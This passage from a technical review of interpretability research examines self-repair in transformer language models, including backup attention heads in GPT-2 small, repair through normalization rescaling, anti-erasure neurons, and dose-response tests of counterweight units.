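| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
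| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads' contributions do not add up exactly to the margin because other components, such as the MLP layers, also affect it.

Gong and colleagues attribute the model's resilience to the backup heads, whose contribution nearly tripled. But the contribution of the other 133 heads changed by about the same amount. Those heads include the two negative heads, so the end of copy suppression probably explains a good part of the change, though the study does not break that change down. On these figures, the backups supplied a little under half of what the name movers had contributed.

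The rise also appears in individual heads. Backup head 10.6 attends strongly to the right name even in the intact model, but contributes only 0.07 to the margin. Its contribution increases to 0.21 without the name movers.

Removing both groups shows how much each compensates for the loss of the other. Removing the eight backups alone reduced the margin by 0.30 and removing the three name movers alone reduced it by 0.28, but removing all eleven heads reduced it by 1.30. Gong and colleagues report this as 1.9 times the expected damage, which they calculate by adding the effects of removing each of the eleven heads by itself (0.67). The joint damage was 2.2 times the sum of the two group removals (0.58). About half of the margin still survived, and the model completed 71% of the sentences correctly, so even the two groups together are not a bottleneck for completing the name.

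### Freezing the backups

Joint removal shows that the backups matter once the name movers are gone. As with Ye's small transformers, it does not show that a change in the backups' output matters. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups, holding each one's output at its value from the intact run, so that the backups still made their normal contribution but could not respond to the removal.

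Freezing the backup heads lowered the margin by a further 0.57, twice the drop from removing the name movers, so at least some of the repair is an active response. But the backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, so preventing that rise should have lowered the margin by about as much if nothing else had changed. Other components, or the final normalization, probably made up some of the difference.

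The response was also gradual. When the researchers turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%, which is nearly a straight line with no sudden jump.

### How well the score finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backups fell. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. They compared several ways of ranking the heads:

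| Basis of the ranking | Condition of the model | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method | intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both | 0.941 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' | intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | intact | 0.96 |
| Change in direct effect on the margin | both | 0.971 |

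The main comparison, 0.941 against 0.665, supports the claim that standard importance scores overlook backups. However, a researcher who knows what a name mover looks like can also find its backups in the intact model, without removing any heads. Most of the heads whose activity correlates with that of the name movers are backups, as are most of the heads that attend to the right name. Co-ablation offers a way to search for backups without knowing what to look for.

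The score of 0.941 also makes co-ablation seem more precise than it is. Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, so a method can score well while ranking many other heads near the top. Four of the eight heads that co-ablation ranked highest were known backups.

The evaluation may also be circular, because *Interpretability in the Wild* identified the backups by removing the name movers, which favors any method that does the same. In response, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set of five heads that attend and copy like name movers but contribute little in the intact model. Co-ablation recovered these heads with a score of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing one head at a time.

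Other controls tested whether any disturbance of similar size would expose the same heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage caused, size of effect on the output and depth in the network. Removing these sets gave a recovery score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The result also held with mean and resample ablation, and became stronger when the researchers kept the model's normalization from adjusting to the removal.

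Finally, the researchers tested whether the eight heads that co-ablation ranked highest play the same role as the known backups. Freezing these eight reduced the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random sets varied widely. When the researchers removed the eight along with the name movers, the margin differed by 0.99 on average from the margin after removing the name movers and the known backups. With random heads in place of the eight, the difference was 1.24. Co-ablation finds heads that matter after the name movers are removed, but these heads only roughly match the known backups.

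### Weaker results beyond this circuit

No other circuit has a documented list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues had to measure repair another way. After removing a set of heads, they froze each remaining head in turn and ranked the heads by how much further performance fell. They then compared this ranking with the one from co-ablation on separate prompts. They did this in GPT-2 small for the name movers and three other kinds of head: those that steer attention away from the repeated name, those that detect repeated tokens, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text.

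The rankings were positively correlated in 11 of 12 tests, but only weakly. The correlation averaged 0.123 across the four kinds of head, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, and ranged from 0.030 for the heads that detect repeated tokens to 0.204 for the name movers. Co-ablation therefore predicts little about how much repair each head performs, even in this circuit, where it finds the labelled backups well. This may be because most heads perform almost no repair, which would make their order largely noise.

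The researchers also tested eight other models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they removed four induction heads plus ten heads chosen by co-ablation, and compared the damage with that from removing the same four plus ten random heads. Co-ablation's choices did more damage in all eight models, by a factor of 6.7 on average across the families. But a gradient-based method that used only the intact model averaged 6.9, and without one model, Qwen2.5-7B, co-ablation's average falls to about 3.6. These tests, too, are evidence of redundancy, but they don't show whether the other heads changed their output in response to the removals.

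## Repair by normalization and by neurons that stop cancelling

The name movers and their backups belong to one narrow task, and the researchers who found them removed exactly the heads that the task depends on. In ordinary text, a head that helps with one word may do nothing for the next thousand. Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair across a large sample of ordinary text, removing one attention head at a time instead of a whole layer or a known group. They found repair in every model family they tested, but some of it did not come from any head or layer taking over.

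### Single heads on ordinary text

The main experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training dataset. For each token, Rushing and Nanda recorded every head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then applied resample ablation to one head and recorded how much that logit changed. They repeated the procedure with smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, sometimes with fewer tokens.

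Most heads have almost no direct effect on most tokens, so an average over the whole sample would be mostly noise. The researchers therefore analysed each head only on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest (up to 20,000 tokens). The results describe self-repair on the tokens where the removed head had been contributing most.

On those tokens, many heads in the later layers showed positive self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so the logit still fell by a small but noticeable amount. It varied widely between heads, even within one layer. McGrath and colleagues had estimated that about 70% of the loss came back in Chinchilla's middle layers, but no single percentage fits all the late heads in these models.

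The amount varied just as much from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For two of the heads, the model made up for part of the loss on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. When it was more, the correct token scored higher without the head. A third head often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect hardly predicted how the logit changed when the head was removed. The researchers suggest that this is because the model may repair the loss of that head almost completely. The correlation for single heads was as poor as it had been for whole layers in Chinchilla, where they had suspected that the cause was removing so much at once.

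The heads in the last layer were the most puzzling. In a Pythia model, the attention and MLP layers at the same depth work in parallel, so neither receives the other's output. A head in the last layer therefore has no other head or MLP layer after it, and the effect of removing it should exactly equal its direct effect. Removing it often had a smaller effect, and only the final normalization could have compensated.

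### How a shorter stream raises the remaining scores

The final normalization divides the residual stream vector by a scale, S, proportional to the vector's length. (GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. Llama uses RMSNorm, which does not, but the argument is the same for both.) If an ablation shortens the vector, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything that remains in the vector has a larger effect on the output.

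For a head in the last layer of a parallel model, the size of this effect follows from a little algebra. Let z be the final stream in the intact model, u the direction that raises the token's logit, and Δh the change that the ablation makes in the head's output. The dot product z · u measures how far z points along u. With S′ for the scale after the ablation,

logit before = (z · u) / S

logit after = (z · u) / S′ + (Δh · u) / S′

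The first term in the second line is the old logit multiplied by S/S′. The second term is the change in the head's direct effect multiplied by the same ratio, because Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives their result:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose a token has a logit of 12, the removed head had been contributing 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Then

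change in logit = 0.02 × 12 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27

If the scale had not changed, the logit would have fallen by 0.5. The difference of 0.23 between that and the actual change counts as self-repair, although no component has taken over the head's function and nothing downstream has computed anything new.

Subtracting the change in direct effect from both sides leaves a simpler expression for the repair itself:

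repair by normalization = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + change in direct effect)

The second bracket is the part of the logit that comes from everything except the removed head. The repair therefore depends on how much support the token has from other components, and hardly at all on what the head was contributing. If the logit is 12 and the ratio is 1.02 in each case, heads of different importance compare as follows:

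| Direct effect lost | Support from everything else | Repair | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.20 | −1.80 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.23 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 11.9 | 0.24 | +0.14 |

The last row is an overshoot. This can happen when a head writes a long vector, which affects the scale, but adds very little in the direction of a particular token. This probably explains at least some of the overshooting on ordinary text.

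Even a ratio of 1.02 can matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that a head's direct effect is often notable once it exceeds 1, while the logits of two tokens can differ by about 10. Rescaling by 2% changes a gap of 10 by 0.2, a fifth of that threshold.

Rescaling, however, multiplies every logit by the same factor, leaving aside the fixed constants that some models add, so it cannot change which token comes first. Suppose "baseball" has a logit of 12 and "football" has 11.8, and we remove a head that gave 0.5 to "baseball" and nothing to "football". At the original scale, the logits would be 11.5 and 11.8. With a ratio of 1.02, they become 11.73 and 12.04. Rescaling recovers nearly half of what "baseball" lost, but "football" is now the prediction, and its lead is very slightly larger than it would have been without the repair. So a positive self-repair score for the correct token does not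 mean that the model has kept the correct answer. If the answer does survive a removal in the last layer of such a model, the other components were already giving it enough support.

### Why removing a head usually shortens the stream

If c is a head's output, the squared length of the stream without it is

|z − c|² = |z|² − 2 (z · c) + |c|²

The stream becomes shorter when z · c is more than half of |c|², which means the head's output points broadly the same way as the total. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common because the outputs of different components are often correlated. They expect the effect to be stronger where the head has a high direct effect, since other components are then probably promoting the same token. By choosing the top 2% of tokens, they may therefore have selected cases where normalization repairs more than usual.

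In an invented example, the stream has a length of 100, the head's output has a length of 5, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Removing the output shortens the stream to 97.6, so the ratio of the original length to the new one is 1.025. Resample ablation replaces the output with another vector. If this vector also has a length of 5 but is orthogonal to the remaining stream, the length rises only to 97.7 and the ratio is still 1.023. Output from an unrelated text is unlikely to align with the stream, so it seldom restores the lost length.

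Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, again on the top 2% of a million tokens. The ratio was above one on 90.66% of the tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages may not be typical.

Zero ablation tends to distort the scale most because it removes the head's output without replacing it. Zero-ablating another last-layer head in the same model could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting that token, which only the normalization could have caused. But for one head in GPT-2 small, all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

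Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves "intentionally". They now think the repair that comes from normalization is a side effect of ablation changing the length of a vector, and they warn that other apparent repairs may be side effects too. An ablation can put the network into a state that no input would produce and that it was not trained to handle. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalization scale at its original value while ablating.

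*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) adopts the second remedy, treating the normalization scale as a constant when using gradients to rate the importance of a model's parts. Without this step, the ratings usually became less accurate. One test removes the input tokens rated most important and measures how much the output changes. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.2 1B's score on this test fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the fixed scale. Qwen2.5-3B was an exception, scoring slightly higher without it.

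Edin and colleagues also found a kind of passive repair inside single attention heads. A head divides its attention among earlier positions using weights that must add up to one, so weight removed from one position moves to the others. If a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, its output is 1. When an experimenter suppresses attention to the first position, its weight moves to the second and the output is still 1. The output drops to 0 only when the experimenter suppresses both, which moves all the weight to the third position. The researchers found such cases in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 of them on average, depending on the model and dataset. This kind of repair affects experiments on what a head attends to, but it cannot make up for the loss of the whole head.

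### Neurons that stop cancelling

Rushing and Nanda call the other mechanism they studied anti-erasure. If a later component normally cancels 0.7x of an earlier component's contribution of x, removing the earlier component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair.

This works only if the later component responds to the earlier one. As Rushing and Nanda note, a third component further upstream might instead push one up and the other down. The contributions in the intact model would look the same, but removing the earlier component would leave the −0.7x in place, so the logit would drop by the full x with no repair.

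The copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small behave this way, as do the late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so each neuron has its own direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda could ask which neurons were responsible.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" removed a head in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, it selected the neuron whose direct effect rose the most. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the removal. Because the layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, measuring only the layer's total effect would have shown an increase in support without revealing that the largest contribution came from a neuron suppressing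 the correct token less.

The method of picking neurons calls for some caution, because a neuron whose contribution rises a lot is more likely to have started low. A search for the largest rise would therefore find some negative starting values even if the changes were random.

To see how concentrated the repair was, Rushing and Nanda removed a late head in each of four models and calculated what fraction of its direct effect each neuron in the final MLP layer restored. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens. They also observed informally that the repair by the few most responsive neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's repair.

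The researchers estimate that about 60% of the other neurons changed very little, while the remaining 40% changed by small amounts that mostly cancelled out. For example, if a few neurons rise by 0.5 in total, while hundreds of others rise by a total of 0.6 and hundreds more fall by a total of 0.6, the layer's net repair is 0.5. The few neurons account for all of that repair but less than a third of the layer's total movement up and down. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 most responsive of 4,096 neurons accounted for about half of the total movement.

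Anti-erasure also doesn't explain all the repair by neurons. In the smaller models, the most responsive neurons typically had negative direct effects before the removal. In Llama-7B, the average direct effect was negative only for the single most responsive neuron. The others presumably added new support or strengthened their existing support.

The neurons involved also change with the text. For the Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten most responsive neurons on each of the tokens with the most repair. No neuron appeared in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. They suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of related tokens, which would also explain why the same neurons often recur within one prompt. On ordinary text, an experimenter therefore can't list a head's repairing neurons in the final MLP layer once and then freeze them, as they can with the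 eight labelled backups of the name movers.

### How much of the repair is normalization?

Rushing and Nanda divided the repair on each token into the change in the direct effects of later heads, the change in the direct effects of later MLP layers, and a remainder. Since they measured all direct effects with the original normalization scale, the remainder is the contribution of the change in scale.

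They expressed this remainder as a fraction of the removed head's direct effect, which becomes enormous when the direct effect is small. In the example with a logit of 12, the repair was 238% for a head that contributed 0.1. They therefore kept only the top 2% of tokens and limited each token's fraction to between 0 and 100% before averaging. The average was around 30% in many layers of most of the models.

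This figure is the share of the head's direct effect that normalization restores, although Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as the share of self-repair that normalization explains. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and the model repairs 0.6 after the head is removed, with normalization supplying 0.3 of the 0.6, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

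The capping makes the 30% average even harder to interpret. Normalization could restore 30% of the loss on every token, or it could restore more than the entire loss on three tokens in ten and do nothing, or even make matters worse, on the other seven. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge something close to the second possibility and present the 30% as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

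An independent measurement confirms that the effect is large enough to matter. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small twice, once with the original normalization scale and once with the scale recalculated after subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream. Later layers cannot respond in this calculation, so any difference between the two results comes from the final normalization. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the absolute difference averaged 49% of the size of the recalculated effect (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%). This average includes cases in which the change of scale made the loss worse.

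Baroni and colleagues also showed that GPT-2 can work without this kind of normalization. They replaced each variable scale with a fixed number, one normalization step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. Models with up to 1.5 billion parameters still predicted text almost as well as before. In these models S/S′ is always 1, so repair by normalization cannot occur, and the two ways of calculating a direct effect agree exactly.

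In the original models, though, certain "confidence neurons" in the final MLP layer seem to make the model more or less confident by changing the scale. They affect all logits about equally. Removing them from GPT-2 medium made its predictions worse, but removing them from the version with fixed scales had no effect. Normalization repair may therefore not be entirely passive. Removing a head from an earlier layer may change what such neurons write, and the resulting change of scale would be counted in Rushing and Nanda's remainder even though it began with an active response.

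Two results from 2026 might seem to conflict with the 30% estimate, one because it gives a much smaller number and the other because repair stands out more clearly when normalization is frozen. The four measurements concern different things:

| Work | Intervention | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | resample ablation of one head | fraction of the head's direct effect that the final normalization restores | around 30%, with capping |
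| Baroni and colleagues | subtraction of one head's output from the final stream | difference that the final normalization makes to the direct effect | 49% of the average effect |
| Ahmad and colleagues | swap of one or two neurons towards the opposite answer | share of another neuron's changed contribution that rescaling explains | at most 4.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | zero ablation of three name movers | how well a ranking of heads finds the known backups | 0.941 normally, 0.983 with normalization frozen |

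Ahmad and colleagues gave language models statements to judge as true or false, and measured the margin between the logits for the right and wrong verdicts. One or two neurons in each model accounted for about half of the effect. They pushed the activity of these neurons towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and in some runs well past that value. They then measured how much this changed the contribution of another neuron further downstream.

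Rescaling can only multiply such a contribution by the ratio of the old scale to the new one. The amount it explains is therefore

(ratio − 1) × original contribution

The researchers calculated this for one prominent neuron in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron contributed −2.86 to the margin on true statements in the intact model and +4.08 after the strongest intervention, a change of 6.94. The residual stream had grown longer, giving a ratio of 0.89. Rescaling alone would have changed the contribution by −0.11 × −2.86, or about 0.31, which is 4.5% of the observed change and the largest share in any comparison. It could not have made the contribution positive, because the ratio is positive and the original contribution was negative. In half of the comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the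 observed change.

The swap is one reason this result is compatible with the 30% estimate. It replaces a signal with its opposite instead of removing it, and the replacement can be larger than the original, so the stream does not necessarily shrink. Ahmad and colleagues state that their check does not apply to deletions, where they expect the stream to shrink and recommend holding the scale fixed.

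Rescaling changes a whole logit more than it changes one neuron's contribution. If the ratio is 1.02, a contribution of −2.86 changes by about −0.06, so the neuron opposes the answer slightly more. The same ratio adds 0.24 to a logit of 12. Normalization can therefore restore a good part of a lost logit while explaining almost none of the change in any particular neuron. The 4.5% figure is strong evidence that rescaling did not make these neurons stop opposing the answer, but weak evidence about how much of the output normalization preserves when a head is removed.

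Gong and colleagues deleted heads by zero ablation, so normalization should matter in their experiment. They recorded the scale of every normalization step in the intact GPT-2 small, not just the final one, and kept these scales fixed while they removed heads. To find backups, they used conditional co-ablation, which looks for heads whose effect grows once the name movers are gone. Fixing the scales raised its recovery score for the known backups from 0.941 to 0.983.

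The ranking improved because the average growth in effect fell less for the backups than for the other heads. The backups' average fell from 0.076 to 0.062, so about a fifth of their growth had depended on normalization. The other heads' average fell from roughly zero to −0.030. Normalization had inflated the apparent importance of heads in general after the removal, which partly hid the difference between the backups and the rest.

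A ranking can become sharper in this way whether normalization restores 5% or 50% of a lost logit, so the result does not test the 30% estimate. It does show that the shorter residual stream cannot fully explain the backup heads' response, since around 80% of their growth remains when the normalization scale is fixed. That part must come from what the heads and the layers around them compute.

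## Whether removal switches the repair on

A backup head might contribute more once the name movers are gone for either of two reasons. It could be idle in the intact model and switch on when the name movers fail. Or the name movers could always suppress it, in proportion to how strongly they write the name, so that removing them only lifts that suppression. The second explanation does not require the network to detect a failure. It also covers heads and neurons that cancel an earlier signal, since they have less to cancel once the signal is gone.

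An ordinary ablation can't tell these accounts apart because it compares only two conditions. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, a component supplies x, everything downstream adds f, and true self-repair is a switch that turns f from 0 to u as soon as x departs from its normal value, u. But a rule with no switch in it, f = u − x, gives the same output in both of their runs. With u = 3, the two rules differ only when x is somewhere between its normal value and zero:

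| x | f with a switch | Output | f = u − x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (intact) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.5 (halved) | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0 (ablated) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ahmad and colleagues designed an experiment that covers the range in between. They conclude that components that appear to repair a loss were already responding to the upstream signal in the intact model.

### Turning a signal down in steps

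The experiment uses pairs of statements that differ in one detail, such as an athlete's sport, so that one is true and the other false. Four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judged each statement. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs.

They call the one or two neurons that dominate each model's verdict its "core". To measure how much the core contributes, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the opposite statement. In Llama, where the core is a single neuron, the margin for the right verdict, summed over both statements, fell from 7.78 to 3.67, a loss of 53%. In the other three models, the loss was between 54% and 57%. This swap reverses the core's signal, which is a bigger change than removing it. If the margin falls in proportion to the change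 in the signal, removing the core would lower the margin by only about half as much.

After the reversal, the average margin still favoured the right verdict in all four models. A decision can therefore depend heavily on one or two neurons while other components partly compensate when those neurons change.

To turn the core down gradually, Ahmad and colleagues put every value that an experimenter might give a neuron on a single scale, which they call the dose:

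λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter sets, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its ordinary value, 0 sets it to the midpoint, which supports neither verdict, and −1 fully reverses it.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2.5. For the true statement, Δ = 1 − 4 = −3, and setting the neuron to zero gives

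λ(0) = 2(2.5 − 0) / (−3) = −1.67

So zero ablation, which sounds like the removal of a signal, pushes this neuron past full reversal. On the false statement Δ is +3, and the same zero is a dose of +1.67, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal:

| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
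| 0 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average if the reference texts contain as many true statements as false ones. But the dose is calculated by dividing by Δ, so it becomes large for any pair on which the neuron's two activations are close together, and in these data its magnitude reached 5.1. Resample ablation with texts from the same task is about equally likely to change little or to reverse the signal, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind or the opposite kind.

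Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair is variation in dose. This is plausible, given how much McGrath and colleagues' results changed with the replacement text, but Ahmad and colleagues deduced it from the model and did not reanalyze the earlier data.

### What a straight line rules out

The researchers next looked at how other parts of the network respond to each dose. Using only the models' weights, they chose 97 units that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". Each unit does this by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its current activation. Most are single MLP neurons, and most of the rest are parts of attention heads. Of the 97 units, 81 come after a core neuron and can respond to it.

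For each dose, the researchers held the core at that value and gave one later unit the activation it would have on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core in the opposite direction. The resulting drop in the margin is the unit's contribution, E. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They then fitted a straight line:

E = own + γ × λ

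The term "own" is the unit's contribution when the core favours neither verdict, and γ is the slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal fades. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

For the strongest counterweight in Qwen, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, against a measured average of −2.87, and −0.63 at full reversal, against a measured −0.51. The neuron's contribution counts against the right verdict throughout, but it shrinks as the core's signal weakens.

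If the repair worked like a switch, this neuron would change its behaviour only after the core had lost most of its signal. It would still contribute about −2.87 at a dose of +0.5, where the line predicts −2.37. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5 to test the lines' predictions. For the Qwen neuron, the new measurements differed from the line by at most 2.4% of the neuron's full range.

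Across the four models, 68 of the 81 units had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the two new doses (out-of-sample R²), depending on the model, and the typical error was about 9% of a unit's range.

The weights offer some further support. The slope tended to be steeper when the vector that the core writes lined up closely with the weights through which the later unit reads the stream, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Since interventions don't change the weights, this suggests that the coupling is a lasting property of the network. However, the alignment predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it isn't independent evidence about the slope.

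### How far the result goes

The results are better evidence that the response is gradual than that it is exactly linear. The two new doses lie between the doses used for the fit, so any smooth curve through the original points would predict the new responses reasonably well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the line is a good first approximation.

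Each point on a line is also an average over hundreds of statement pairs. If a unit switched on abruptly for every pair, but at a different dose for each, the average could still change smoothly. A straight line through the averages therefore rules out a threshold shared by all prompts, but not thresholds that vary from prompt to prompt.

The claim that removal ends the opposition is only partly true. In the intact model, the Qwen neuron opposes the verdict by 2.95. A dose of zero removes 1.16 of that, or 39%, and the remaining 61% does not depend on the core. Among the 47 units for which the researchers could calculate the core's share, the median was also 39%.

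Deleting the core gives it the same value on both statements, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. In the paper's model, a counterweight's contribution over the pair then returns to "own". The paper's most striking results, in which units that pushed against the right verdict start pushing toward it, mostly require a stronger intervention than deletion. The Qwen neuron's contribution, summed over both statements, rises from −5.7 to +8.7, but only at a dose of −7, far outside the core's range on real statements. By the paper's count, 32 of 53 sign changes happened only past full reversal, where most units no longer respond linearly.

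A unit can have a reliable slope without making up for much of the loss. At full reversal, Gemma's strongest counterweight supplied 31% of the remaining margin on true statements and 22% on false ones, while Llama's supplied less than 2%. Qwen's contribution was still negative at that dose, so the neuron was making the damage worse.

All these results come from one true/false task, read at the single position where the model answers. The straight-line law is established only for doses within the range that the core reaches on natural statements. The researchers also chose the units for their connection to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the network as a whole.

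Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has one explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda had concluded that it probably has several. The evidence does not establish a single explanation, because Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling by the final normalization matters when an experimenter deletes a component, which leaves at least two mechanisms.

### The same test on the name circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the GPT-2 small circuit that completes a name, where other researchers had already chosen the heads and described their roles. They treated two of the name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, as the core. The paired sentences had the two names exchanged, so a full reversal made the core write the wrong name. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers and can respond. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights:

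| Head | Role | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | backup | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 |

Head 10.7 has the largest slope, seven times the next largest. This fits what *Copy Suppression* found in 2023, that the head suppresses whatever name the earlier heads predict. Such a head should suppress that name less as the prediction weakens, and should suppress the wrong name if the core writes that instead.

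One of the three exceptions, negative head 11.10, supports the general picture. Its contribution first fell and then rose as the dose changed. It responds to the core largely through head 10.7, which was free to change during the experiment. When the researchers swapped head 10.7 together with the core, head 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled.

Backup head 10.6 is harder to explain. Its slope was −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero, yet Gong and colleagues had found that its direct contribution tripled when they removed three name movers by setting them to zero. This pattern would be expected if removal switched the repair on. However, the swap experiment also involved two name movers rather than three, and it measured total rather than direct effects. With a different reference value for the measurement, all ten heads had reliable slopes, including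 this one.

The term "counterweight" covers both negative heads, which suppress the right name less after a removal, and backup heads, which support it more. The law therefore describes how a component responds to the upstream signal, but not whether the output has a second source for the answer. In the toy model, f = −x is pure cancellation and f = u − x is full repair from a second source, yet f changes with x at the same rate in both.

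### Whether the backups are dormant

Gong and colleagues describe the same heads as "dormant" backups that an ablation can activate. But their measurements don't show complete dormancy. The eight backups already contributed about a third as much in the intact model as they did after the removal, so the description conflicts less with a standing response than it seems to.

The two descriptions are also partly about different things. Dormancy concerns how much a component contributes in the intact model, whereas a standing response concerns how that contribution would change if the upstream signal changed. A component can therefore contribute nothing and still respond to upstream changes, as the idealised backup in Gong and colleagues' proof does. In the formula q + (1 − q) × b, the backup contributes nothing while the name movers are at full strength (q = 1), but it supplies 0.1 when q falls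 to 0.9 and 0.5 when q falls to 0.5. Although this backup is perfectly dormant in the intact model, its response is linear, so it is a counterweight rather than a switch.

The disagreement is therefore over components that do nothing in the intact model and would still do nothing if the upstream signal weakened a little. Ahmad and colleagues say that such a component would show genuine gating and that their results don't rule it out.

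Both accounts predict the results of removing the name movers and the backups together and of freezing the backups, so neither experiment can settle whether removal switches the repair on.

A better experiment would use conditional co-ablation to find every head that gains influence after the removal, including heads that seem irrelevant in the intact model. It would then turn the name movers down in small steps and record each head's contribution on each prompt separately, since a smooth average could hide many sudden changes. If the response is already active before the removal and roughly linear, the first tenth of the reduction should produce about a tenth of the eventual rise. If a head has a switch, the first steps should produce almost nothing, and most of the rise should come within one or two steps.

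The closest experiment so far is by Gong and colleagues, who turned the name movers down by a quarter at a time and saw the backups' output grow almost steadily. This favours a standing response in the known backups. However, they measured the average size of the backups' output, which can grow without adding support for the right name, and the experiment provides no evidence about heads outside the list of known backups.

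### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Every experiment so far has changed something inside the model. Even when the new value is within the natural range, it appears in a context where it would not normally occur, such as a core neuron taking its "false" value on a true statement. If repair is part of how the network normally works, it should also happen when the signal weakens for an ordinary reason, such as a damaged input.

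In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models handle such inputs. They trained two small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers in test sequences with zeros or other wrong values. They never replaced the last number before the answer. The larger model, which has ten layers, gave the right continuation 95% of the time when 10% of the numbers were replaced with zeros, 67% of the time when 30% were replaced, and 23% of the time when half were replaced.

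They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on reading comprehension, science and common-sense questions. They deleted words, replaced them with words like "the" and "of", scrambled their spelling or added irrelevant sentences. The models often still answered correctly, though less often as the damage increased.

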